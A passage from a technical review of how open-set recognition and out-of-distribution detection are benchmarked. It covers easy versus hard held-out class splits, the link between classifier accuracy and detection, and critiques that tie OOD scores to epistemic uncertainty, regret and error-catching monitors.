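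The other datasets have no such attributes. For cars, Vaze and colleagues used the class names, which consist of make, model, type and year. A held-out car is hard if it differs from a known one only in year or type, and easy if it shares only the make. A held-out aircraft is hard if it belongs to the same family as a known one (the Airbus A330-200 and A330-300, for example), medium if it shares only the manufacturer, and easy if it shares neither. For ImageNet, they took classes outside the standard 1,000 and added up the path lengths from each one to all 1,000 known classes in ImageNet's hierarchy, a tree that places elephants under mammals and mammals under animals. Classes with small totals became the hard set, and those with large totals the easy set.

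| Dataset | Known classes | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 100 | 32 | 34 | 34 |
| Cars | 98 | 76 | – | 22 |
| Aircraft | 50 | 20 | 17 | 13 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |

For the AUROC results, they merged the medium and hard groups, so the hard score for birds covers 68 species.

### Easy and hard results

Vaze and colleagues compared the maximum logit of an ordinary classifier with ARPL, a method that learns a point for each class to represent everything the class is not. These are the AUROC values:

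| Dataset | Maximum logit, easy | Maximum logit, hard | ARPL, easy | ARPL, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 88.3% | 79.3% | 83.5% | 75.5% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% | 82.3% | 87.0% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet | 78.7% | 72.8% | 79.3% | 74.0% |

The easy and hard unknown images go through the same network with the same known classes, so differences in training cannot explain the gap between them. Chance differences between individual classes are also unlikely to explain it. If AUROC varied between held-out classes with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap for birds would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, and the measured gap is 9.0 points.

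Average precision separates the three bird groups further. The maximum logit reaches 67.1% on easy species, 58.2% on medium ones and 47.2% on hard ones. Random scores would get about 25% on each group, because the groups have similar numbers of images.

On ImageNet, replacing the easy classes with the hard ones lowers AUROC by 5 to 6 points. When Vaze and colleagues instead drew unseen classes at random, increasing their number from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.6 points. Openness, a measure of difficulty that depends only on the numbers of classes, would be the same for the easy and hard ImageNet tests and much higher for the test with 10,000 classes.

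### Accuracy on the known classes

Vaze and colleagues also found that networks that classify known classes more accurately tend to detect unknown ones better. Across three methods trained on the standard suite, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. Much of this correlation could come from differences between datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from other digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. The two measures would therefore rise together across datasets even if higher accuracy did not improve detection within any of them.

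Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They kept the dataset (TinyImageNet) and the network design fixed and improved the training step by step, with more passes through the data and stronger random distortions of the images. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 84.2%, and AUROC from 68.9% to 83.0%. AUROC sometimes rose without a matching rise in accuracy. Switching from the maximum softmax probability to the maximum logit added 0.7 points of AUROC without changing the predicted labels. Adding label smoothing, which trains the network to be less than fully certain of the right label, raised accuracy by 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.6.

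They explain the link through calibration. A network is calibrated if the labels it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other confidence level. More accurate networks should be closer to this ideal, so they should be less confident where they are likely to be wrong. But calibration concerns images from known classes. The explanation also depends on confidence falling for images of a new class as it does for difficult images of a known one, which calibration does not guarantee.

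If the link holds, a class split may yield good scores simply because its known classes are easy to tell apart. This effect appears modest. Across the five TinyImageNet splits, the softmax baseline's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, while its AUROC had a standard deviation of only 1.4. Even if the two were perfectly correlated, AUROC would change by only 0.28 points per point of accuracy.

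A new method that comes with its own training recipe can appear to detect novelty better when it has mainly produced a better classifier, and papers often left out the classification accuracy that would have shown this. The published softmax baseline came from networks trained for only 30 passes through the data. Vaze and colleagues trained for 600 passes with better settings, and the AUROC of the same maximum softmax probability rose from 67.7% to 90.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 57.7% to 82.7% on TinyImageNet. The method of Neal and colleagues had led the old CIFAR-10 baseline by 2.2 points, but it trailed the baseline by 2.9 points after both received the improved training. A strengthened version of ARPL and the maximum logit differed by only 0.03 points on average over the whole suite.

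### Better classifiers are not always better detectors

*One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on the same ImageNet classes, each with a different training recipe. Among networks with accuracy up to 76.19%, the level the original recipe reaches, AUROC tended to rise with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, and across all the networks it was 0.04. Most of the networks in the lower range were trained on images altered to fool them, so the rise may partly reflect that kind of training.

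A correlation of −0.08 is too weak to show that accuracy harms detection, but it counts against a general rule that higher accuracy improves detection. It is also compatible with Vaze and colleagues' TinyImageNet experiment, which began with a poorly trained network that was easy to improve. The recipes that raise a ResNet-50 above its usual accuracy work differently, and some train on blends of two images, which narrows the range of the maximum logit and makes its values for known and unknown images overlap more.

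Vaze and colleagues' own ImageNet results also allow for such exceptions. Across different network designs, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 for the hard classes and 0.63 for the easy ones. Within the ResNet family, the correlation was at least 0.99, but those networks differ in size, and a larger network might improve both measures without one causing the other.

Part of the link is simple arithmetic. AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so one can divide the known images into those the network labels correctly and those it gets wrong. If a is the accuracy, then

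$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong}}$$

*One Model, Many Behaviors* measured AUROC separately for the known images a network classifies correctly and for those it mislabels. For the maximum softmax probability, the averages were 90.7% and 67.7%. The second is lower because a network is often unsure about the known images it mislabels. If both values stayed the same, ten more points of accuracy would therefore add 2.3 points to the overall AUROC. For GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from many layers of the network, both values were 89.7%, so accuracy has no such effect. If the gap were similar to that of the softmax score, the 20-point rise in accuracy on TinyImageNet would account for about 4.6 of the 14 points of AUROC gained. The rest would have to come from better separation of known from unknown images.

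### ImageNot and ImageNet-X

In *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* (2021), Belghazi and Lopez-Paz used the features of a trained ResNet-18 to measure how similar ImageNet's 1,000 classes are. They averaged the features of each class, then repeatedly merged the two closest groups of classes until they had a single tree. They took 266 known classes from one side of the tree's top split and 266 held-out classes from the other, and called the result ImageNot.

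Classes that look alike tend to merge early and end up on the same side of such a tree. The held-out classes in ImageNot are therefore less similar to the known classes than those in the hard half of Vaze and colleagues' benchmark, which were chosen for their similarity. ImageNot is still harder than a test against an unrelated dataset, because all its images come from ImageNet.

Belghazi and Lopez-Paz trained each of eight algorithms 60 times on the known classes, varying the network size, the settings and the division of the images. With softmax entropy as the score, a plain ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.869. At a threshold meant to accept 95% of known images, it accepted 94.1% of them and flagged only 38.2% of the held-out ones. Averaging five networks raised AUROC to 0.874, but the share of held-out images flagged fell slightly to 37.5%.

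Only one algorithm, MIMO, flagged significantly more held-out images than plain training. A MIMO network learns to label several images at once. In testing, it receives several copies of the same image and averages its answers. It flagged 40.3% of the held-out images, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points over three divisions of the images, so its lead over a single plain network is small. Softmax entropy was the best uncertainty score. The scores designed for particular algorithms did poorly, including the orthonormal certificates score, which had beaten entropy by 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

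ImageNet-X takes the opposite approach to ImageNot. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) grouped the 1,000 ImageNet classes under 558 parent classes from WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a hierarchy. They then split the classes under each parent between a known set and a held-out set of 500 classes each. For example, Dalmatians are known and Great Pyrenees dogs are held out. With 1,000 classes under 558 parents, at least 116 parents must have only one class, which cannot be paired with another under the same parent.

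They tested nine detectors based on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions that may have included many of the held-out classes. The table gives the AUROC of four of these detectors on unrelated datasets, on a harder set that includes Vaze and colleagues' hard ImageNet classes, and on ImageNet-X.

| Detector | Unrelated datasets | Hard classes outside the standard 1,000 | ImageNet-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
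| NegLabel | 94.8% | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| CLIPN-A | 93.8% | 82.5% | 77.1% |
| NegPrompt | 92.7% | 76.9% | 81.0% |
| CoOp | 92.4% | 67.5% | 76.6% |

NegLabel ranks first of the nine detectors on unrelated datasets, third on the harder set and eighth on ImageNet-X. CLIPN-A and NegPrompt take the top two places on both hard tests, but in opposite order. Two tests of similar classes can therefore favour different detectors, so "hard" does not describe a single property that either test measures.

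Noda and colleagues also found that accuracy can improve while detection gets worse. On photographs from wildlife cameras, plain CLIP labelled 7.6% of known animals correctly. CoOp, which adjusts CLIP's text prompts using 16 labelled pictures per class, raised this to 40.8%, but AUROC with the same uncertainty score fell from 76.4% to 71.4%. On satellite images, CoOp improved both accuracy and AUROC.

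### A better method with the same gap

Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, trained networks to make the features of different classes orthogonal, then trained a classifier on those features. On the Semantic Shift Benchmark, they compared this method with ordinary training, using the maximum logit as the score for both. AUROC is given as easy / hard.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, accuracy | Ordinary training, AUROC | SpHOR, accuracy | SpHOR, AUROC |
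| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | 85.2% | 83.2 / 74.0 | 90.8% | 91.7 / 83.3 |
| Cars | 89.3% | 84.0 / 76.6 | 96.3% | 94.1 / 83.1 |
| Aircraft | 80.2% | 85.2 / 73.7 | 90.6% | 91.5 / 81.1 |

SpHOR improves every score, but hard classes remain 8 to 11 points behind easy ones. Its accuracy is also 6 to 10 points higher, so the table cannot show how much of the gain comes from a better classifier. Bahavan and colleagues also measured the gain against a baseline that scored lower than the original. They could not obtain the pretrained network that Vaze and colleagues used, so they started from different weights. On hard aircraft, SpHOR scores 81.1%, below the 82.3% that Vaze and colleagues reported for the maximum logit with ordinary training.

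One of the smaller SpHOR experiments supports reporting easy and hard classes separately. When label smoothing was added to a version of SpHOR without image blending, AUROC averaged over birds, cars and aircraft rose from 86.9% to 90.2% on easy classes but fell from 79.4% to 79.1% on hard ones. A single average over easy and hard classes would have shown an improvement, even though detection of hard classes had not improved.

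The benchmark is still in use. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the amount of label smoothing for each training image and reports gains of up to 4.7% on the benchmark. The gains are in both accuracy and detection, so the same question about their source arises.

### Similar to a person or to the network

Critics of designed splits can object that attributes, names and dictionaries describe how people group things, and a network may group them differently. Vaze and colleagues concede that car names need not reflect how similar the cars look. A model restyled the following year can look quite different, while two models from the same maker can share most of their bodywork.

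Another weakness of the ImageNet ranking is that it adds up the distances to all the known classes instead of using only the distance to the nearest one. Suppose the known classes are 99 dog breeds and a teapot. A wolf at a distance of 4 from each dog and 20 from the teapot has a total of 416. A coffeepot at a distance of 2 from the teapot and 20 from each dog has a total of 1,982. The coffeepot would count as very easy, although a network could readily mistake it for a teapot. *probly* (2026) describes the hard ImageNet classes as those most visually and semantically confusable with the known ones, but the ranking doesn't compare images.

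The SpHOR results can be used to check whether similarity as judged by people predicts difficulty for a network. Bahavan and colleagues report 90 pairs of easy and hard AUROC values for different training methods, scores and datasets. In nine pairs, the classes ranked as hard were easier to detect. Most of these reversals are small, but with a score that combines features and logits, one network had an AUROC of 56.3% on easy aircraft classes and 65.6% on hard ones. With the maximum logit, the easy classes were easier to detect in all 30 pairs, so the human ranking failed only with other scores.

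Using a network to measure similarity creates a different problem, because a test built around one network's errors is unfair to that network and may not be hard for others. ImageNet-O, for example, consists of images of unknown classes chosen because they fooled a ResNet-50. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) tested 525 networks on it in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, and ResNet-50 did worst.

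Galil and colleagues instead build a separate test for each network. They take ImageNet classes outside the standard 1,000 and measure the network's average confidence on 150 images from each. They sort the classes by this average, form overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes, and select 11 groups ranging from easiest to hardest. They then test the network on 50 other images from each class in a group. All 525 networks did worse as difficulty rose and were close to chance on the hardest group.

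Difficulty now means difficulty for the network under test, but the results are harder to compare. The middle group contains different classes for different networks, so two networks with the same score on it may fail on different classes. A developer also needs labelled pictures of a new class to tell which group it will fall into.

Designing a split also reintroduces the designer's choice, which random selection was meant to remove. For birds, Vaze and colleagues sampled one million ways of choosing the 100 known species and kept the one that made the held-out species hardest. They ranked the species by attributes rather than by any detector's score, so the search could not directly favour a method. But it produced an extreme split, and a method's result on that split does not estimate its average over splits.

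Researchers can combine the two approaches by drawing the known classes at random many times and sorting the held-out classes by similarity after each draw. Each difficulty level then gets its own average and standard error. This takes as much training as any other test with many random splits, and it still requires a measure of similarity.

### Reporting results by class

Publishing the result for every held-out class removes the need to choose a measure of similarity in advance. Suppose a network has learned a set of bird species that includes the American crow. The table of invented results gives the miss rates of two detectors on five held-out species. Each species has the same number of images, and each detector's threshold accepts 95% of images of known species.

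| Held-out class | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pelican | 3% | 19% |
| Puffin | 4% | 21% |
| Hummingbird | 6% | 24% |
| Kingfisher | 7% | 20% |
| Fish crow | 95% | 31% |
| Mean | 23% | 23% |

Both detectors have the same FPR95, but A almost always accepts the fish crow, which looks a lot like the American crow. A reader who saw only the mean might expect A to catch about three fish crows in four, but it catches one in 20. Testing on more random splits would make the mean more precise without revealing this. Reporting separate averages for easy and hard classes would reveal it only if the hard group contained few other birds.

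The viceroy butterfly looks almost the same as the monarch, but only the monarch is one of ImageNet's standard classes. Galil and colleagues found that each of the 525 networks they tested labelled more than half of the viceroy pictures as monarchs. A detector could still flag some of those pictures, since a network can choose a label with low confidence, but a paper should list the miss rate for a class like this separately.

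Miss rates for single classes are noisy when each class has few images. The bird dataset has about 29 test images per species, so a measured miss rate near 40% has a standard error of about 9 points. If all 34 hard species had a true miss rate of 40%, the highest measured rate among them would still be about 59% by chance. A measured rate of 95% would be far above that. Papers should therefore report the number of images along with each rate, and retest the worst classes on new images before treating them as blind spots.

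## The case against judging uncertainty by class novelty

A detector that accepts a fish crow as an American crow has failed to detect a new class. This doesn't necessarily mean that its uncertainty estimate is wrong, but many researchers treat the two errors as the same. According to *probly*, a software library for uncertainty estimation, OOD detection mostly serves as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty, because an input from an unfamiliar distribution is the prototypical case of ignorance.

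Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on known classes can measure uncertainty about which of those classes an input belongs to, but that this uncertainty is not the probability that the input comes from outside those classes. They think a better score or benchmark cannot fix the problem, because training does not require the network to learn what distinguishes its known classes from everything else.

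### Justified doubt and unjustified confidence

Scores computed from the logits can fail when an image of a known class is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, such as a keyboard and a mouse on the same desk, and a good network should divide its probability between the labels. Li and colleagues tested networks on the images that human annotators had given more than one label. The networks were much less certain about these images than about other known ones, and the AUROC for separating them from pictures of objects outside the 1,000 classes was only about 0.6. A held-out-class test counts high uncertainty on such images as a false alarm, even though the uncertainty is justified.

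Logit scores also fail when a new class gets a confident label. Li and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small network, to tell CIFAR-10's automobiles from its trucks and then showed it dogs. It labelled many dogs as trucks, almost as confidently as it labelled real trucks, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. Larger networks made similar errors. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confidently labelled pictures of striped textures. A threshold on its maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of known images also accepted 66% of texture images, 70% of wildlife photographs and 77% of pictures from other ImageNet categories.

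One of the paper's examples does not support its argument. It uses BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, BART's miss rate was about 95%, the rate random scores would give. But SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so BART can label these pairs correctly. This is covariate shift, and accepting the inputs may be the right behaviour.

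### A network that never learned to tell dogs from cats

Scores computed from features have a different weakness. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. The network labelled 95% of test images from these classes correctly, but the Mahalanobis distance separated them from held-out dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The features of the dogs overlapped almost completely with those of the cats. To tell cats from airplanes and trucks, a network only needs to recognise something like fur, which dogs also have.

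This example shows that detection can fail almost completely, but not how often that happens. It has only a few known classes, which are very different from each other, and the held-out class closely resembles one of them. When Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz trained networks on five random CIFAR-10 classes, softmax entropy detected the other five with an AUROC of 0.80.

To find out how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the features of each of four ImageNet networks, as an oracle like Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz's. The oracles still confused many known images with pictures from other ImageNet categories. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, because a detector cannot use a difference that the features don't contain. "Irreducible" is slightly too strong, because a linear oracle can miss differences that appear only when features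 are combined nonlinearly. The oracle's error is therefore only an estimate of the irreducible error.

Even when known and unknown classes have different features, a detector may miss the difference. The Mahalanobis distance combines deviations in every direction of feature space, but only a few directions separate known images from a given OOD dataset. Li and colleagues therefore computed the distance using only the 32 to 256 directions along which the known and OOD features together vary most, choosing the number that gave the best AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But for one vision transformer, the directions that worked best for detecting other ImageNet categories made textures and wildlife photographs harder to detect. A developer without examples of the unknown classes cannot know which directions to keep.

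### Ensembles, outliers, an extra class and larger networks

Li and colleagues use a thought experiment about unlimited data to argue against relying on ensembles. Ensembles seem like the natural answer because disagreement between their networks is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. But as a network trains on more images of known classes, the range of plausible weights shrinks and epistemic uncertainty approaches zero. New classes would still exist, but the epistemic score could no longer detect them. To illustrate this, they fitted a final layer on the features of a trained ResNet-18 to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and represented the remaining uncertainty about that layer's weights with a Gaussian distribution. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of a single network.

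The argument holds only if the known data determine the weights. That is plausible for one layer on top of fixed features, but much less so for a whole network. The networks in an ensemble may keep disagreeing about new classes however much known data they train on, like the two digit classifiers that disagree about a letter B.

Experiments also show that disagreement carries some information about novelty. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and scored images by mutual information. The AUROC was 0.860 for detecting CIFAR-100 images and 0.872 for detecting house numbers. Mutual information also beat two other measures of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports the same advantage but cautions that it can depend on the kind of shift and the test set-up. Neither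 result addresses the thought experiment, which concerns what happens as the training set grows.

Outlier exposure trains the network on unrelated images as well, and rewards it for giving every known class the same probability on them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, u is the uniform distribution over the known classes and α sets the weight of the outliers. When Li and colleagues applied this to a CIFAR-10 network, it became better at detecting most of the OOD datasets they tried, but not MNIST digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Its accuracy on known classes also fell by more than 10% when the pictures came from another source or were corrupted. The network had in effect learned to be uncertain about unfamiliar-looking pictures, including those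 of known classes.

Adding an "unseen" class had a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "unseen" class. The network recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

Larger networks do better, though progress is slow. The largest one tested, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, missed 56% of pictures from other ImageNet categories, compared with 77% for the ResNet-50. Its oracle error on these pictures was still more than 5%, and the best practical detector fell well short of the oracle. Combining a logit score with a feature score helped on textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two OOD datasets.

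### Two targets: density ratio and regret

Paplhám and colleagues make the objection more precise by comparing the ideal score for each purpose. For OOD detection, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the ideal score is the ratio of the OOD density to the known-class density. This ratio depends only on the input distributions, so replacing the network or changing all the labels would not affect it.

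Even a perfect model of the known data is not enough to compute this ratio. Li and colleagues give an example in which known inputs are numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs come from one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. A score based only on how unlikely an input is among the known data flags numbers far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.855. The density ratio, $e^{2x-2}$, increases with x and has an AUROC of 0.921. The first score does worse because it raises false alarms on numbers like −3, which are rare but almost certainly known.

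For epistemic uncertainty, Paplhám and colleagues propose regret as the target. Regret is the network's expected loss on an input minus the expected loss of the best possible predictor:

$$\text{regret}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\ell(\hat{y}(x), y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\ell(y^{*}(x), y)\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}(x)$ is the network's prediction, $y^{*}(x)$ is the best possible prediction, and the average is over the true distribution of labels for that input. The best predictor's loss is the aleatoric part, which training cannot remove. The table gives three invented cases, using the logarithmic loss common in training.

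| True labels (cat / dog) | Network's output | Expected loss | Best possible loss | Regret | Softmax entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 50% / 50% | 90% / 10% | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 0.325 |
| 100% / 0% | 60% / 40% | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 | 0.673 |

The first image is ambiguous, and the network's equal split of probability is the best possible prediction, so entropy is highest and there is no regret. The second image is just as ambiguous, but the network assigns far too much probability to "cat", so entropy is low and regret is high.

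The mutual information computed from an ensemble estimates regret. For an exact Bayesian model, it equals the regret under the logarithmic loss, averaged over the posterior distribution of the weights. Researchers who evaluate mutual information by OOD detection are therefore testing an estimate of regret against the density ratio.

The two targets can differ widely on held-out classes. Suppose a network must choose a known label, and the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Every known label is wrong for a picture from a held-out class, so the network and the best possible predictor both have a loss of 1. The regret is therefore zero on the inputs that an OOD detector should flag. Allowing "unknown" as an answer changes this, but it also gives the network a task it was not trained for.

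### Fourteen methods, ranked by each target

Measuring regret requires the true distribution of labels, which ordinary datasets do not contain. Paplhám and colleagues used CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and treated the annotators' votes as the true distribution. They trained networks with 14 uncertainty methods, including ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and several Bayesian approximations. For each method, they rejected the most uncertain test images and measured the average regret on the rest. They averaged this over all rejection rates, then rescaled it so that a perfect ordering of the images scores 0 and a random one scores 1.

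The ranking of the methods by AUROC for OOD detection had little correlation with their ranking by regret (0.18 for near-OOD data and 0.04 for far-OOD data). Random variation in training does not explain the disagreement, because the regret rankings from two training seeds had a correlation of 0.93. The AUROC rankings for near-OOD and far-OOD data were almost identical.

None of these tests used held-out classes. The near-OOD data were CIFAR-100 images, and the far-OOD data were the other datasets that OpenOOD v1.5 pairs with CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 comes from the same image collection as CIFAR-10, so a test with held-out CIFAR-10 classes might well give a similar result, but these figures don't show that it would.

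The correlations are also imprecise. If one treats the 14 methods as a random sample of all methods, the 95% confidence interval around 0.18 extends from about −0.4 to 0.65, which rules out close agreement between the rankings but not moderate agreement. The disagreement is common, but its size depends on the data and the loss. With two other loss functions, the correlations on CIFAR-10H were between 0.22 and 0.53. On APPA-REAL, a collection of faces whose ages many people guessed, they were 0.64 and 0.47. On eight smaller image collections, including plankton and tree species, the median correlation was 0.21 after Paplhám and colleagues excluded three collections with unstable regret rankings.

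On CIFAR-10H, the images with high regret are almost the same as those with high expected loss, with a correlation of 0.99. A method that does well on regret is therefore mainly good at finding images from known classes on which the network does badly. The low correlations with OOD detection suggest that OOD detection is a poor guide to how well a method finds errors on known classes, which matters even to readers who do not care how epistemic uncertainty is defined.

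Splitting uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts does not reliably solve the problem. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh compared 18 methods on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). For the 12 that estimate the two parts separately, the estimates had rank correlations of at least 0.78. A high AUROC for the epistemic estimate is therefore weak evidence that it measures something the aleatoric estimate does not. Paplhám and colleagues caution that the true components can be correlated too. The correlation between them was 0.87 on CIFAR-10H, so highly correlated estimates do not by themselves show that a method has failed.

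### Judging a monitor by the errors it stops

Safety engineers have a more practical objection. A monitor, meaning a component that checks a network's outputs in use, exists to stop wrong predictions before they cause harm. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, therefore argue that researchers should count the wrong predictions a monitor stops, wherever the inputs come from. They call this out-of-model-scope detection. The scope of a network f is the set of inputs that it labels correctly:

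$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \text{true label of } x\}$$

A perfect monitor flags every input the network misclassifies and no others. Under this definition, nobody has to decide how much an image must change before it counts as out-of-distribution (OOD). In one example, brightening the images reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. An OOD detector that flagged all the brightened images would block four correct labels for every wrong one.

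Guérin and colleagues then asked how safe a system would be with a perfect OOD detector. They simulated one by using the true source of each image, for two network designs and 27 OOD datasets. Nine datasets contained new classes, and the rest contained altered images or images designed to fool the network. Even for new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half the cases. All the missed errors were in-distribution images that the network misclassified.

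That 7% depends on the mix of images. Suppose a network mislabels 500 of 6,000 known test images, and the test also contains 4,000 held-out images. A perfect OOD detector would catch 4,000 of the 4,500 errors, or 89%. With only 400 held-out images, it would catch 400 of 900 errors, or 44%. If new classes are rare in use, most errors may come from known classes, and even a detector that perfectly identifies held-out classes would miss them.

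They also compared six real detectors and found that different ones did best at OOD detection and at error detection. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching OOD images. But this comparison pooled new classes with blurred, brightened and deliberately misleading images, so it does not show that new classes alone would give the wrong ranking.

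Other researchers have adopted the idea. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses it to study how to choose a monitor's threshold, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to vision-based landing.

### Rejecting new classes and mistakes together

A related task, selective classification with OOD data, lets the system decline to answer and penalises every wrong answer. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that rejecting a known image does no harm if the network would have mislabelled it. The system must therefore separate correctly labelled known images from everything else, whereas ordinary OOD detection separates all known images from unknown ones.

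The following invented results for one network show what this changes:

| Test images | Accepted | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known, correct label | 5,400 | 100 |
| Known, wrong label | 300 | 200 |
| Held-out | 1,600 | 2,400 |

In a held-out-class test, the system flags 300 of 6,000 known images, which counts as a false-alarm rate of 5%. But it had misclassified 200 of those 300 images, so it blocks only 100 of its 5,500 correct answers, or 1.8%. The system misses 40% of held-out images. Across known and held-out images together, it lets through 1,900 of 4,500 wrong answers, or 42%.

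Judging uncertainty by whether the predicted label is correct, instead of whether the class is new, can reverse a comparison between two scores. Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on wildlife photographs. The energy score, a smooth version of the maximum logit, separated these photographs from known images better than the maximum softmax probability did. But it was no better at separating them from correctly classified known images, and it was worse at separating correct predictions from wrong ones. Its advantage in OOD detection came from giving lower uncertainty to misclassified known images. This reduced false alarms, which improves OOD detection, but it also means that the system accepts more wrong labels.

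Xia and Bouganis add that it may not matter here whether a score mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, since the system should reject both an ambiguous image that it would mislabel and an image from a new class. They propose a combined score that behaves like the softmax score for most images but assigns higher uncertainty to those with unusual features. This score matched or beat the softmax baseline across their tests, while existing OOD detectors did not do so consistently. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) also combines two scores. It offers one version for developers who have only in-distribution data and another for those who also have a sample of OOD data.

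Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, derived the best possible way to combine the two concerns. Let r(x) be the network's expected loss if the input belongs to a known class, and let g(x) be the density ratio. The developer chooses the smallest acceptable share t of known images to accept, and a weight α between 0 and 1 for the cost of accepting OOD inputs. The ideal score is

$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\, t}{1-\alpha}\, g(x)$$

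With α = 0.5 and t = 0.9, the density ratio has a weight of 0.9. An ambiguous known image with r = 0.5 and g = 0.1 gets a score of 0.59. An image of a dog that the network mistakes for a truck might have r = 0.02 and g = 3, for a score of 2.72. An ordinary image with r = 0.02 and g = 0.1 gets 0.11. A threshold of 0.3 would reject the first two and accept the third. No threshold on r alone or g alone could do this.

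The formula still contains the unknown density ratio. Franc and colleagues prove that no algorithm trained only on known data can get arbitrarily close to the optimum for every possible OOD distribution. This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out good performance on the new classes that actually occur. Their method avoids the problem by also using unlabelled inputs recorded while the system is in use, some of which are OOD.

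### Two replies in defence of held-out classes

Defenders of the test can point out that every held-out image the system accepts gets a wrong label, so each one is an error by Guérin and colleagues' own standard. Guérin and colleagues concede that in their experiments with new classes, a perfect OOD detector never blocked a correct prediction. Their complaint about OOD inputs that the network handles well applies to brightened images and to BART's sentence pairs, but not to held-out classes. The miss rate therefore counts real errors, though it leaves out those on known classes. The false-alarm rate is open to more criticism, because it counts every flagged known image as a fault, including those that the system was right to flag.

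The other reply is that open-set recognition does not depend on a theory of uncertainty. Its aim is to label known classes and reject new ones, and a score that does this is useful whether it measures regret, the length of a feature vector or something else. On this view, Li and colleagues have shown that many scores do this badly, not that the aim is wrong. Their strongest examples are themselves held-out-class tests. They had to hold out the dogs to find that a network with 95% accuracy could barely detect them.

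This reply works only for papers that claim to detect new classes. Researchers who use the test to support a claim about epistemic uncertainty need to argue that it coincides with class novelty, and the CIFAR-10H evidence makes that harder to assume. Some recent papers have responded to the objection. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) runs the usual OOD test but adds Li and colleagues' argument as a caveat. Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, omit the test. They want to measure uncertainty about which label probabilities the annotations support, and they evaluate it by how well the system can use it to decide when to decline to answer.

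### Which claims the test can support

A score can detect held-out classes well without measuring uncertainty well on known classes, and the reverse is also possible. A score that is 0 for every known image and 1 for every held-out one has a perfect AUROC, but it gives no information about which known images are ambiguous or mislabelled. Rejecting known images by this score would be no better than rejecting them at random. If a score instead equals the true regret on every known image, it could still take any values on held-out images, so its AUROC could be anything.

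A held-out-class test can therefore support claims about what share of images from certain new classes a particular network and score flag, and whether one method flags more of them than another. It cannot show that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty accurately, that its uncertainty would fall with more training data, or that it will catch mistakes on known classes. Researchers can check whether it catches such mistakes with the same test images, by measuring how well the score separates known-class images the network classified correctly from those it misclassified. Checking regret requires several human labels per image. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues more generally that one should start with the decision to be made and the consequences of getting it wrong, and define uncertainty from there.

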